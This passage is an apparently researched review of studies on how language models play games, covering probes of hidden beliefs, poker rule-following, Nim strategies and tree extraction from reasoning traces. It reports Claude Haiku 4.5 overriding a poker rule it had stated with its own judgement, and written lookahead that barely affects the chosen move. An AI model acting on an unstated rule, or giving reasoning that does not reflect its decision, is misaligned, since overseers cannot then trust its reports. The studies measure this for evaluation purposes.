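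With the text rulebook, GPT-4o found the rule far more often, and its correct answers rose from 4 to 16. With images of the pages, it found the rule in five more questions than with the text but gave one fewer correct answer. It missed the rule in only 3 questions, but in 12 it found the rule and still answered wrongly. In many such cases it had misread the board.

In a Kingdomino example, the model interpreted the picture correctly but misunderstood what counts as a territory. A territory scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns. The pictured kingdom had five connected grassland squares with three crowns and one swamp square with two, so it was worth 5 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 17 points. The model counted only the grassland squares close to the crowns and answered 3 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 11.

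A model can also replace the rule it was given with one that seems more sensible. The formal description of the game *farmers* left out two rules, under which players who buy or grow one kind of goods should lose any other kind they already hold. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the omission. But when Świechowski and colleagues asked for the next position under the rules as written, the Gemini models answered as if the missing rules were there. Similarly, a model tested on a variant of Connect Four might explain the variant correctly and still play the familiar game.

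The strongest models in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* played disguised versions of Tic-Tac-Toe about as well as the ordinary game, so faulty memory is a less likely explanation for the mistakes in Tic-Tac-Toe.

### Estimating what is hidden

In Battleship or poker, reading the position also means estimating what the player cannot see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu studied this in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), using Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

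- a repeated game in which two players each choose A or B, and the model must work out how often its opponent chooses each
- a simplified poker with three players and 20 cards, in which each player holds one card and the highest card left at the end wins
- The Chameleon, in which one player doesn't know a secret word and tries to hide that from the others

The researchers compared what a model said about the hidden fact with what they could read from inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small formula that predicts a fact from those numbers. For an opponent's card in the poker game, it works like this:

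1. The models play 2,000 hands, and the researchers record the opponent's actual card in each.
2. They save the hidden state h from a middle layer at the last word of the prompt, just before the model chooses its action.
3. On 65% of the hands, they fit weights W and constants b so that Wh + b gives a high score to the card the opponent really holds. A further calculation turns the 20 scores into probabilities.
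4. They use 15% of the hands to choose settings and the remaining 20% to test the probe.

The model does not change. If the probe predicts well on new hands, the hidden state contains information about the card that a weighted sum can extract.

The probes were more accurate than the models' own statements in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use a different method. A model may therefore contain more accurate information than its answers do.

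The comparison favours the probe, however, because the researchers trained it on many correct answers and gave the models no such practice. If the hidden state records each of the opponent's past choices, the probe can also use a weighted sum to calculate how often the opponent chose A, even if the model never calculated it. The study compared the probes with random guessing and with always giving the most common answer, but neither comparison rules this out.

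Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the information affects play by adding numbers to the hidden state to push it towards a particular belief, such as that the opponent holds a high card. They then compared the model's actions with those it takes when the belief is true. In the repeated game, the actions moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, where chance would give 50%. For gpt-oss in the poker game, the result was close to chance.

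The link between belief and action looks weak, but some of that weakness may be reasonable. In the study's sample prompt, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns it 4.2 or 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. Random payoffs give the model an action like this about half the time, and its belief about the opponent should not affect its choice in those games. If pushing worked in half of those games by chance and in 90% of the others, the overall rate would also be 70%. The model may also act on a belief using different numbers from the ones that help a probe read it.

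A clearer problem was that the models preferred the first option. They often chose A with a probability above 90% when it was the best reply to the opponent's estimated strategy, but they chose B much less reliably when B was the best reply. Writing the estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently earn the models more points. In the repeated game, the models were also instructed to give only the letter of their choice, so they couldn't reason in writing first.

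The models' internal estimates became less reliable as the games went on. In the repeated game, the agreement between a model's updates to its estimate and the updates probability theory requires fell by more than half within ten rounds. If the same happens in Battleship, where every shot changes the probabilities, a model could start with sensible shots and gradually stop following its own advice.

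### Applying the rule

To test separately how a model applies a rule, a tester has to know what the model read and which rule it meant to follow. Wang met both conditions in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) using Texas Hold'em poker, where each player has two private cards and shares up to five others with the table. A player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more).

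The rule in the study compares two numbers. Equity is the share of the pot a player can expect to win if the hand is played to the end, which is simply the chance of winning if one ignores ties. Pot odds are the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If a player must pay 10 chips to stay in a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. With no further betting, a call breaks even when equity equals the pot odds. With an equity of 0.42, it gains 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average.

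Wang's reference rule adds a margin of 0.05:

- Fold if equity is below the pot odds.
- Raise if equity is more than 0.05 above the pot odds.
- Otherwise call.

For each decision, a program estimated the true equity from 500 simulated deals. The prompt required the models to write their own estimates of equity and pot odds, restate the rule, announce a decision and then give the move. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 put equity at 0.42 and pot odds at 0.167. It restated the rule correctly, and since the threshold for raising was 0.217, it should have raised. Instead it announced "call", with the explanation that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

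Haiku made 1,928 decisions that the program could read in full, and 62.1% of them agreed with the reference rule. Wang sorted the disagreements in which all the written steps were readable, and did the same for DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason:

| Source of the disagreement | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 cases) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Equity estimate off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
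| Plausible estimates and correct rule, misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

Haiku misapplied the rule in about one decision in nine, and DeepSeek in about one in 32. DeepSeek's larger problem was estimating its equity. A tester who looked only at the moves could easily have missed this difference.

Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of its 218 misapplications, calling, checking or folding when the rule said to raise. Wang argues that mistakes in comparing two numbers would go both ways, so the model must have been overriding the rule. But when the rule says to raise, every possible mistake is too cautious. The 99.5% would be stronger evidence if the study also showed how often the rule told Haiku to fold. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are zero, so the rule, taken literally, nearly always says to raise, because any equity above 0.05 is enough.

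Two other findings support the idea that Haiku could often apply the rule but by default overrode it with its own judgement of the hand. Haiku's stated equity was above the threshold by 0.19 on average, too much for most of these cases to be close comparisons. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically and ignore doubts about the quality of its hand, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference rule rose from 60.6% to 68.8%.

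That judgement may not always have been bad poker. The reference rule, which Wang describes as a simple fixed standard and not as optimal play, ignores bluffing, position and the size of a raise. A good player might well call in the example above, but Haiku's decision would still contradict its own rule. The shares in the table depend on the reference rule, because it determines which decisions count as disagreements.

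In these tests, the prompt supplied the rule, and the model only had to copy it. The results therefore show how well the models apply a rule they are given, not whether they follow their own advice.

### Does it help to put the rule in the prompt?

In a separate experiment, Wang gave four players in the same game different instructions. Wang told one player only to win chips, one to reason step by step, and one to play in a "tight-aggressive" style, and gave the fourth the reference rule. The table shows how often their decisions agreed with that rule.

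| Instruction | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win chips | 53.1% | 55.9% | 54.7% |
| Reason step by step | 61.0% | 56.9% | 54.4% |
| Tight-aggressive style | 55.5% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Follow the rule | 54.6% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Giving the models the rule, rather than just telling them to win chips, made little difference to Haiku, lowered Flash-Lite's agreement by 6.6 points and raised DeepSeek's by 5.2. Each figure comes from 254 to 558 decisions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Wang concludes that supplying the rule does not reliably help.

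But the players didn't receive the rule Wang used to score them. The prompt told them to "call or raise" whenever equity was above the pot odds, while the reference rule requires a raise once the difference exceeds 0.05. A player who always called with a strong hand would have obeyed the prompt and been marked wrong. These players also had to give their move without any written reasoning, unlike the ones told to reason step by step. A loosely worded rule did not help by itself, but a firmer instruction did help in the mechanical version, which had the exact rule and written steps.

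### Announcing the decision and giving the move

The models' moves nearly always matched the decisions they had just written down. Both the step-by-step players and the models that wrote out their estimates had to put their decision on a separate, labelled line before giving the move. The move contradicted that line in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek (in the test where it wrote out its estimates) and 1.8% for Flash-Lite.

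Wang also tried to work out the decision from the models' ordinary reasoning, with a program that looked for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last one it found. By that method, the moves contradicted the decision in 26.4% of cases for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. Most of the difference came from the program, because a model often mentions several options before choosing one, and the program could easily pick up an option that the model had rejected. It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's answers.

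Anyone who infers a model's intention from its reasoning trace can make the same mistake. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, earlier reported a knowing-doing gap in poker, using another language model to score whether actions matched the reasoning. But some of their cases are hard to explain as misreading. For example, the small model Qwen2.5-3B reasoned that a ten and a three were weak and that it should fold, and then raised.

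The labelled line is also an easy test, because it comes just before the move and the model only has to repeat one word. Passing it doesn't show that a model will act on advice it gave in another conversation, or even much earlier in the same one.

Some models choose a move and then fail to give it in a usable form. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested 76 models, and 54 of them had games that ended abnormally. Of the models' faulty replies, 62.1% were unreadable to the game program, and the other 37.9% contained illegal moves. Scoring all of these games as losses would mix up weak chess with trouble following the required format.

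Even a strong model can fail this way. In a game called *battlebrushes*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact position after five moves in only 30% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did so every time. Świechowski and colleagues at one point attribute this to the game's complexity, but elsewhere report that Pro recognised all the relevant facts and repeatedly wrote them in the wrong format. The scores fit the second explanation. Pro's wrong answers received no credit even for partial overlap, as happens with unreadable answers, whereas a readable answer with a few mistakes would have earned most of the credit.

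### How to read a mismatch between advice and play

A model that gives good advice and then makes a bad move may have misread the board. If so, its advice is still a fair guide to how it plays when it reads the board correctly, and it should play better when the tester uses clearer notation or lists the occupied squares. Its advice should also predict its moves better in simple positions than in crowded ones.

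An override is a more serious problem for anyone relying on the advice. If Haiku recommends raising with a clear advantage but keeps calling because its hands look weak, it is playing by a rule it did not state, and making the cards easier to read wouldn't change that. But the mistakes tend to go in the same direction, so a tester can learn to expect them, for instance by checking whether a model that recommends attacking keeps choosing defensive moves.

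An unreadable move is almost no evidence about a model's strategy, so a tester should count such moves separately and let the model try again. When the mistake lies in a hidden estimate, the stated estimate can be poor evidence of what the model has computed, and a good estimate does not guarantee a good move. In Battleship, it is therefore worth asking the model where the ships probably are and comparing its answer with both the true probabilities and its next shot.

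An error doesn't always reveal which step went wrong. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) sorted the illegal moves of models trained on chess games. Moving a piece that does not exist is clearly an error about the position. But jumping over a piece could be an error about the position or about the rules, and ambiguous errors of this sort were among the most common. *TsuGO* (2026) found that misread stones were a fairly rare cause of wrong answers to Go problems. More often, the model never properly examined the correct move, which is a failure to look ahead.

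Small error rates at several steps can also add up to a large mismatch between the rules a model states and the moves it makes. Suppose a model always recalls the right rule and gets each of the other four steps right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the move, the model will play correctly about 81% of the time (0.95^4), and nearly one move in five will contradict its own correct advice.

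## Do models act on the lookahead they write down?

A model can write down a correct line of play and still choose its move on other grounds, much as Claude Haiku 4.5 stated a poker rule correctly and then overrode it. Sixing Chen and colleagues looked for this in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, using four-in-a-row. Two players take turns putting a piece on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, and the first to line up four wins. Pieces can go on any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, where they drop down a column. The researchers expected the game to be rarer than chess in training text, which would make it harder to play from memory.

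The tournament had 27 entrants, counting three models twice because they played at two reasoning settings. Every pair played four games, for a total of 1,404. For 13 entrants, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers could get only reasoning summaries. They analysed the other 14 entrants, which took part in 1,092 of the games and produced 9,696 readable traces.

GPT-5 then turned each trace into a search tree by listing every move the model had explicitly considered. A move the model might play now has depth 1, an opponent's reply to it has depth 2, the model's follow-up has depth 3, and so on. The breadth of a tree is the number of moves at depth 1, and its maximum depth is the depth of its deepest move. If a model considers two moves and imagines a reply to only one of them, the tree has breadth 2 and maximum depth 2.

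To check GPT-5's work, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand, ten from each entrant. None of them had played a part in developing the extraction prompt. The researchers measured similarity as 1 minus the number of edits that turn one tree into the other, divided by the size of the larger tree. The average was 0.956. GPT-5 got the maximum depth right in 98.6% of traces and the whole tree in 75.0%, and when it got a tree wrong, the typical difference was a single move. It was less reliable further down:

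| Depth | Annotator's moves that GPT-5 found | GPT-5's moves that the annotator also listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 93.0% | 92.5% |
| 3 | 89.5% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 83.7% |

The errors went in both directions. At depth 3 and beyond, GPT-5 listed 158 moves and the annotator listed 164, so deep moves that GPT-5 left out do not explain why the trees are shallow.

### Breadth, depth and winning

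Entrants with larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger trees and won more at high reasoning effort than at medium. But the trees were mostly wide and shallow. Average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48, with a mean of 1.78. A depth of 1.00 means the model never wrote down a reply to its own move.

When Chen and colleagues predicted win rates from breadth and depth together, breadth was a significant predictor (coefficient 0.075, p = 0.0025) and depth was not (−0.015, p = 0.82). Fourteen entrants are too few to settle how much each matters, particularly since those that searched more widely also tended to search more deeply. The p-value for depth implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.16 to +0.13, so depth could still matter as much as breadth.

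People seem to look further ahead in the same game. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) estimated a depth of 4 to 6 by fitting a search program to people's moves and measuring the length of the best line in the program's tree. They warn that the result is higher than what players reported, that the later moves in such a plan are vaguer than the first few, and that the program often keeps searching after its decision has settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower depths. Comparing people with models also means comparing an estimate of unspoken thought with a count of written moves, so the true difference could be smaller than it looks.

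In the human study, players gained 90 points over five sessions on the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 46 of those points to overlooking fewer features of the board and 36 to deeper planning. Chen and colleagues, however, say that deeper search is the main reason people get better at the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a depth of about five only for its model of an expert, which it bases on people with hours of practice. A language model playing the game for the first time may be closer to a human beginner.

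### Three ways to use a tree

To find out whether the models used their trees, the researchers tried to predict each move from the tree in the trace. They scored positions with a function, h, that rewards pieces near the centre and counts four patterns, provided the opponent hasn't blocked them: two connected pieces in a line, two unconnected pieces in a line, three in a line and four in a line.

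h = w₀ × (own centrality − opponent's centrality) + Σ wᵢ × (C × own patternsᵢ − opponent's patternsᵢ)

The weights w measure how much each feature matters. A player with C above 1 gives more weight to its own threats than to the opponent's, and entrants with a higher C won more often.

The researchers then compared three rules for giving each candidate move a value V:

- **Full tree:** score the positions where the written lines end and work backwards by minimax. At a position s with further moves below it, V(s) is the highest V among the next positions if the model is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is.
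- **Discounted:** V(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × (that highest or lowest V). At the end of a line, V(s) = h(s).
- **Myopic:** V(s) = h(s) for the position right after the candidate move, whatever the trace says about later moves.

The number γ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the discounted rule is the same as the full-tree rule, and at 0 it is the same as the myopic one. Under all three rules, the probability of a move is proportional to exp(V).

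The following invented tree has two candidates, A and B, with the score h of each position in brackets:

```
A (+3)
   reply A1 (-2)
   reply A2 (+1)
B (+2)
   reply B1 (+1)
   reply B2 (0)
      follow-up (+4)
      follow-up (+2)
```

Under the myopic rule, A is better because it scores +3 and B scores +2. Under the full-tree rule, the opponent answers A with A1, so A is worth −2. The opponent answers B with B1, because B2 would let the model reach +4, so B is worth +1 and is the better move. Under the discounted rule, the two moves tie at γ = 0.25, and A is better when γ is lower.

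The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 73%, and the full-tree rule gives it 4.7%. The fitting procedure adds up −ln(probability) over all the moves played, and a lower total means a better fit. If the language model plays A, this turn adds 0.31 to the total for the myopic rule and 3.05 to the total for the full-tree rule.

The researchers had to leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which had fewer than 20 usable turns. The myopic rule fitted better than the full-tree rule for all 13 remaining entrants. Only the myopic rule predicted the move correctly on 1,236 turns, and only the full-tree rule did on 512. The best value of γ was close to zero for every entrant, and the full-tree rule did worse the deeper a model had searched. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that tree search was essential for predicting people's choices.

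A fourth rule scored every legal move with h, without using the trace. It did worse than the others, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that the trees contain information about the decision. Some of the other rules' advantage is automatic, because every tree kept in the analysis included the chosen move. GPT-5 counted the model's final move as one of its candidates, and the researchers dropped turns in which that move was missing from the tree. A random guess is right half the time when a trace has two candidates, but only one time in 30 on a board with 30 empty squares.

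### Is the comparison fair to the full tree?

Random extraction errors probably can't explain the result, since most trees were correct or off by one move. But the full-tree rule has other disadvantages that could make a model look more myopic than it is.

One is that the trees are lopsided. In the 140 hand-transcribed traces, the annotator found 800 candidate moves and only 186 replies, so more than three quarters of the candidates had no reply. The full-tree rule scores those candidates right after the model's own move, before any reply can lower the score. Suppose two candidates both score +2, and the trace examines a reply only to the favourite. The reply adds an opposing piece, the favourite drops to +1, and the full-tree rule predicts the other move. A sensible player would know that the opponent will reply to the other move too. The search program in the human study largely avoids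 this problem because it always extends the line that currently looks best. If a move leads only because no reply to it has been examined, the program examines its replies next.

The scoring function also doesn't account for whose turn it is. When White has three in a line with the fourth square open, White wins immediately if White moves next, but Black can block if Black does. Both positions get the same score. This matters little for the myopic rule, which only scores positions where the opponent moves next, but the full-tree rule scores positions with either player to move.

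The trees also leave out the model's own verdicts. If a model writes that a line "loses by force", the tree records only the moves, and h evaluates the final position. *ReJump*, another method for turning reasoning into trees, at least keeps the order in which a model visits the steps, including when it goes back to check one. Under GPT-5's instructions for four-in-a-row, if a model mentions that the opponent needs three more squares to complete a column, GPT-5 enters them as three alternative replies, although the model was describing one threat. Comparing GPT-5's trees with a human annotator's wouldn't reveal this if the annotator did the same.

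All of these problems would push γ towards zero and get worse in deeper trees, which is the pattern Chen and colleagues found. They did run a model-recovery analysis, which means generating choices from a known rule and checking whether the fitting procedure identifies it. That can detect a procedure that favours the simpler rule, but it can't show that the full-tree rule fairly describes how a language model would use its lookahead. They acknowledge that other features, or another way of computing values, might describe the models better.

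### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Their deletion experiment avoids these difficulties because it doesn't use the scoring function. It works like this:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 labels each paragraph of a trace. A paragraph may describe the board, analyse a particular candidate move (a branch), announce the final decision, or do none of these. The labels also record how deep each paragraph looks.
2. A program deletes some of the paragraphs.
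3. The player receives the shortened trace and chooses a move again.
4. The researchers count how often the move changes.

With only the final decision deleted, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking changed its move 2.1% of the time. The other deletions removed the final decision as well as part of a branch, either the one for the move the model had chosen or the largest of the others:

| What the researchers deleted from the branch | Chosen move's branch | Largest other branch |
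|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0% | 1.2% |
| Everything except the depth-1 paragraphs | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| As above, but with deeper paragraphs restored too | 3.7% | 1.7% |

So the analysis of the chosen move clearly mattered, but restoring the depth-1 paragraphs removed nearly all the effect. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well lowered the rate by only another 0.4 points. The deeper paragraphs look like what *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) calls "decorative" thinking, meaning steps with little causal effect on the answer.

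Chen and colleagues conclude that the shallow evaluation of a move drives the choice. But the depth-1 paragraphs also name the move, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of evaluating it from the effect of mentioning it. After a whole branch is deleted, the model may not think of that move again, and restoring any paragraph that mentions it might be enough for the model to choose it. Even without the branch, the model returned to its original move in 68% of cases, perhaps because the paragraphs describing the board already pointed to an obvious threat.

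Deleting lookahead in the chosen branch is likely to have only a small effect, because that lookahead has usually confirmed the choice, and a player who loses the confirmation still has no reason to change. Lookahead matters most when it shows that a tempting move fails. The right-hand column comes closer to testing that, because deleting the deeper paragraphs about a rejected move should sometimes make the move tempting again, and it hardly ever did. But the figures are averages over many turns, so they would not show it if lookahead overturned the first impression on only a few. A better test would look at the turns on which the myopic and full-tree rules predict different moves.

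Deleting text from a trace is an imprecise test. Macar (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that artificial edits to reasoning have small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling, where the model writes a new continuation. A model may also restate a deleted step if it can go on reasoning after the edit. Still, the 32% figure shows that deletion can have a large effect here, so the near-zero figures are some evidence. A more precise test would change the lookahead instead of removing it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* does this by slightly altering the numbers in a step and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. In four-in-a-row, one could edit a written reply so that it wins for the opponent and see whether the model abandons its move.

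Together, the two experiments make it fairly likely that these models give little weight to their deeper lookahead, but they don't establish that the models give it none.

### Which models, and why?

Leaving out the proprietary models can't have made the other 13 entrants look myopic, but it limits how far the finding generalizes. GPT-5 or Claude might use lookahead that weaker players ignore. The readable models show no sign of this, since the ones that searched more deeply fitted the full-tree rule worse. But all the entrants date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody has repeated the analysis on the strongest models of 2026.

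A model could also look ahead without writing it down. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examined models' hidden states over a range of tasks. It found that this unwritten planning was short-range as well, with models mostly working from one step to the next.

Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations. The models' architecture may be bad at carrying values back up a tree spread over thousands of words. The models may have learned to respond to striking threats instead of comparing final positions. Or relying little on their own lookahead may be reasonable, because they often get later positions wrong. The third explanation fits Świechowski and colleagues' finding that even Gemini 2.5 Pro got more positions wrong after five moves than after one. Architecture is unlikely to be the whole obstacle. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* reports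 that search can make language models play significantly better, and one of its two methods trains the model to write out the search tree itself.

### What happens to "plan a double threat"?

A myopic player can still make a double threat. Suppose White has two neighbouring pieces in the middle of an otherwise empty row:

```
. . . W W . . . .
```

If White adds a third piece beside them, White can complete four at either end, and Black can block only one. The scoring function registers this right after the move, so no lookahead is necessary. Completing or blocking a line of four doesn't require lookahead either, for the same reason.

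Planning a double threat, by contrast, requires a depth of five. With a single piece in the row, White has to place a second, wait for a reply, place a third, wait for another reply and then complete the line. No entrant's average maximum depth reaches five. A myopic player might play these moves anyway, because two connected pieces already score well, but it would be following the pattern rather than a plan. Its reasoning trace could still describe the whole plan correctly.

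Short lookahead does the most harm when a player needs to prevent a double threat. In the Tic-Tac-Toe position with X on opposite corners and O in the centre, O loses by taking a corner and draws by taking a side. But the corner looks better right after the move, because it closes two of X's open lines and the side closes only one, so a player who stops at depth 1 takes the corner. Considering X's reply as well would lead the player to take the side.

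The best recent models almost never fall for this kind of trap, even when the researchers disguise Tic-Tac-Toe as a number game. They may be using lookahead to depth 2, or they may have recognised the game and remembered the answer. So the four-in-a-row result doesn't show that language models never act on lookahead.

A model can also choose good moves without a strong internal concept of a double threat. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three small models on Tic-Tac-Toe by rewarding legal or optimal moves, and the models improved a great deal. Training made the best model's internal representations of boards from different stages of the game much easier to tell apart, but its representations of boards that called for different strategies, such as blocking, stayed much less distinct. The models chose matching moves on rotated or mirrored versions of a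 board only about 57% of the time, although some mismatches may be between equally good moves.

If a model recommends planning a double threat, making one in a game or describing one in a trace is only weak evidence that it follows its own advice. A tester needs positions in which the move that prepares the double threat looks worse at first than another move, such as one that makes three in a line but is easy to block. A solver can find such positions and confirm that only the preparing move wins. If the model chooses the more tempting move there, it isn't using the plan described in its advice and trace.

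## Does supplying the strategy, adding search or training on play close the gap?

A model might describe a double threat and then play for something else for several reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three explanations for a similar gap in how models reason about other people's beliefs. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it without prompting, or contain the right information without that information affecting its choice of action. Remedies can help distinguish between these explanations. For example, a prompt that only asks for a strategy can't help a model that is unable to produce one.

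The gap closes only if the model's moves agree more often with the strategy it states. Better play alone doesn't show this, because a model that copies its moves from a solver will play well whatever it would have advised. Few studies of these remedies measured how often moves and stated strategy agree.

### Working out the rule before moving

In *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had models work out a winning strategy before choosing a move. One of their games is a single-pile version of Nim in which players take turns removing one, two or three items, and whoever takes the last item wins. The winning strategy is to leave a multiple of four. If the opponent then takes k items, the player takes 4 − k and leaves a multiple of four again.

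With five items left, the right move is therefore to take one. That leaves four, so the opponent must leave one, two or three, and the player takes them all. If the player takes two instead, the opponent can take the remaining three. In one of the study's examples, two copies of a model debated this position. One copy correctly argued for taking one item because that leaves a multiple of four, but the debate still ended with a decision to take two.

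The remedy has four steps:

1. The model extracts the rules from the prompt: what the game is, how to win and which moves are legal.
2. It writes down how to judge a position, a winning strategy and tactics for the endgame.
3. It rewrites the original prompt to include this advice.
4. It reads the rewritten prompt and chooses a move.

The researchers tried this on 20 Nim positions and compared it with two simpler prompts. One asked for a reason and then a move, and the other also told the model to think step by step. The table shows how often each model chose the optimal move.

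| Model | Reason, then move | Step by step | Strategy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 84% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82% | 88% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 99% | 98% | 99% |

The procedure doesn't tell the model about multiples of four, so GPT-4o-mini must already have been able to work out the right moves. Its gain fits the explanation that a model can have an ability but not use it without prompting. The procedure helped less in Chomp, a game with no known general winning rule. Working out a strategy first gave 24% optimal moves on average in that game, compared with 26% for thinking step by step.

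Oh and colleagues scored the moves but not the strategies, so their results can't show whether moves and strategies came closer together. The strategy prompt also included the current position and asked for the winning strategy "in this turn", so a model may have chosen its move when it stated the strategy and repeated it later.

The benefit was less reliable over whole games. Oh and colleagues added the strategy step to two other methods, in which a model either revises its answer or takes a vote among several answers. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash played 50 games per condition against GPT-4o. The win rate rose in nine of the 16 comparisons and fell in seven, although the researchers describe the improvement as consistent. The win rate rose in all four comparisons on ordinary Nim and fell in six of the eight on Fibonacci Nim, where a player may take up to twice as many stones as the opponent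 just took.

In one Fibonacci Nim example, a model gave a better-sounding strategy but a worse move when the prompt contained the word "Fibonacci". Facing 20 stones, it took 7 to leave 13, a Fibonacci number. Without the word, it took 2 to leave a multiple of three. Oh and colleagues present the first answer as the better one. But after a player takes 7, the opponent may take up to 14 stones, so it can take all 13 and win. The correct rule is to write the pile as a sum of non-neighbouring Fibonacci numbers, here 13 + 5 + 2, and take the smallest, so taking 2 was the winning move, although the model chose it for a bad reason.

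Unlike the Nim rule, the betting rule that Wang supplied in the poker experiment had no reliable benefit, but it was also harder to apply. The Nim rule requires only one easy calculation on a number in the prompt. The poker rule requires an estimate of the chance of winning, which the models often got wrong, and the players who received it had to move without writing any reasoning.

Reasoning before acting can help even when it doesn't make the model more certain about its situation. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) decoded a model's beliefs from its internal states and measured how far its actions fell short of the best ones given those beliefs. Over 3,194 decisions, reasoning first cut the average shortfall from 0.467 to 0.268, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. This is evidence that reasoning can help a model act on the information it has, but the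 study compared actions with decoded beliefs, not with advice.

Models trained to reason may already carry out much of the Nim procedure. With the full procedure, which adds a debate, Qwen3-4B's non-reasoning mode achieved 98% of its reasoning mode's win rate on four versions of Nim.

### Calculating the best button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues measured a knowing-doing gap in a bandit problem and tried to close it with reinforcement learning. They used Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models that Google released in 2024.

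In the bandit problem, a player faces several coloured buttons. Each one pays a random reward around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, and the player has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Pressing only the best button so far may mean never finding a better one. A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) deals with this by giving each button a score, made up of its average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks as the player presses it more often. One of the study's worked examples uses a bonus of √(1/n), where n is the number of presses:

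| Button | Presses | Average reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | −1.91 | −0.91 |
| Green | 1 | 1.41 | 2.41 |
| Red | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| Yellow | 0 | unknown | unlimited |
| Orange | 0 | unknown | unlimited |

UCB tries yellow next, because an untried button outranks all the others. A greedy player presses green again.

The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and then act on them in 64 bandit problems of 50 presses each. The researchers counted the model as "knowing" if its calculation gave the right button the highest score, even if the numbers were slightly off. For "doing", they called a press optimal if it went to the button with the highest true score, and greedy if it went to the best button already tried and that button was not the optimal one.

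Gemma's calculation was right 87% of the time. In those cases, the model still made the greedy press 64% of the time, according to the study's introduction. In the detailed results, it made the greedy press 58% of the time and the optimal press 21% of the time.

These definitions make the gap narrower than it sounds. Once a player has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, so a greedy press counts as optimal. Every greedy mistake therefore happened while at least one button was untried. The model had calculated that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried. When the researchers made the 27-billion-parameter model try every button at the start, it came close to UCB's results.

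The bandit result shows a failure to act on a stated calculation, and missing knowledge doesn't easily explain it. But it is a failure to explore, and Tic-Tac-Toe has no squares with unknown payoffs, so the result can't explain why a model leaves a row open.

### Training on rewards

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on the rewards from their own play. The model writes some brief reasoning and an action, and the game returns a reward. In Tic-Tac-Toe the reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A reply without a valid action costs 5 points. The training then makes the text of successful replies more likely by maximising

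min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.05 × KL

Here A is how much better the result was than expected, and r is the new probability of the text divided by its probability when the model wrote it. "Clip" limits r to between 0.8 and 1.2, which keeps one lucky game from changing the model too much. If A is 2 and r has risen to 1.5, the first part of the formula gives 2.4 instead of 3, and making the text still more likely doesn't raise that value. KL measures how far the model has moved from its original version.

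The reward depends on the move, and a good move gets the same reward whether or not the reasoning supports it.

The 2-billion-parameter model improved a lot at Tic-Tac-Toe. The table gives its average reward per game when the prompt listed the legal moves.

| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The model started at a very low level. In the study's sample game it moves first, and a first player who moves at random averages about 0.30 against a random opponent (58.5% wins minus 28.8% losses). After training, the model broke even with the tree search, which had beaten it in nearly every game before training. But it scored only 0.75 against the random player, well below a careful first player's score of close to 1.

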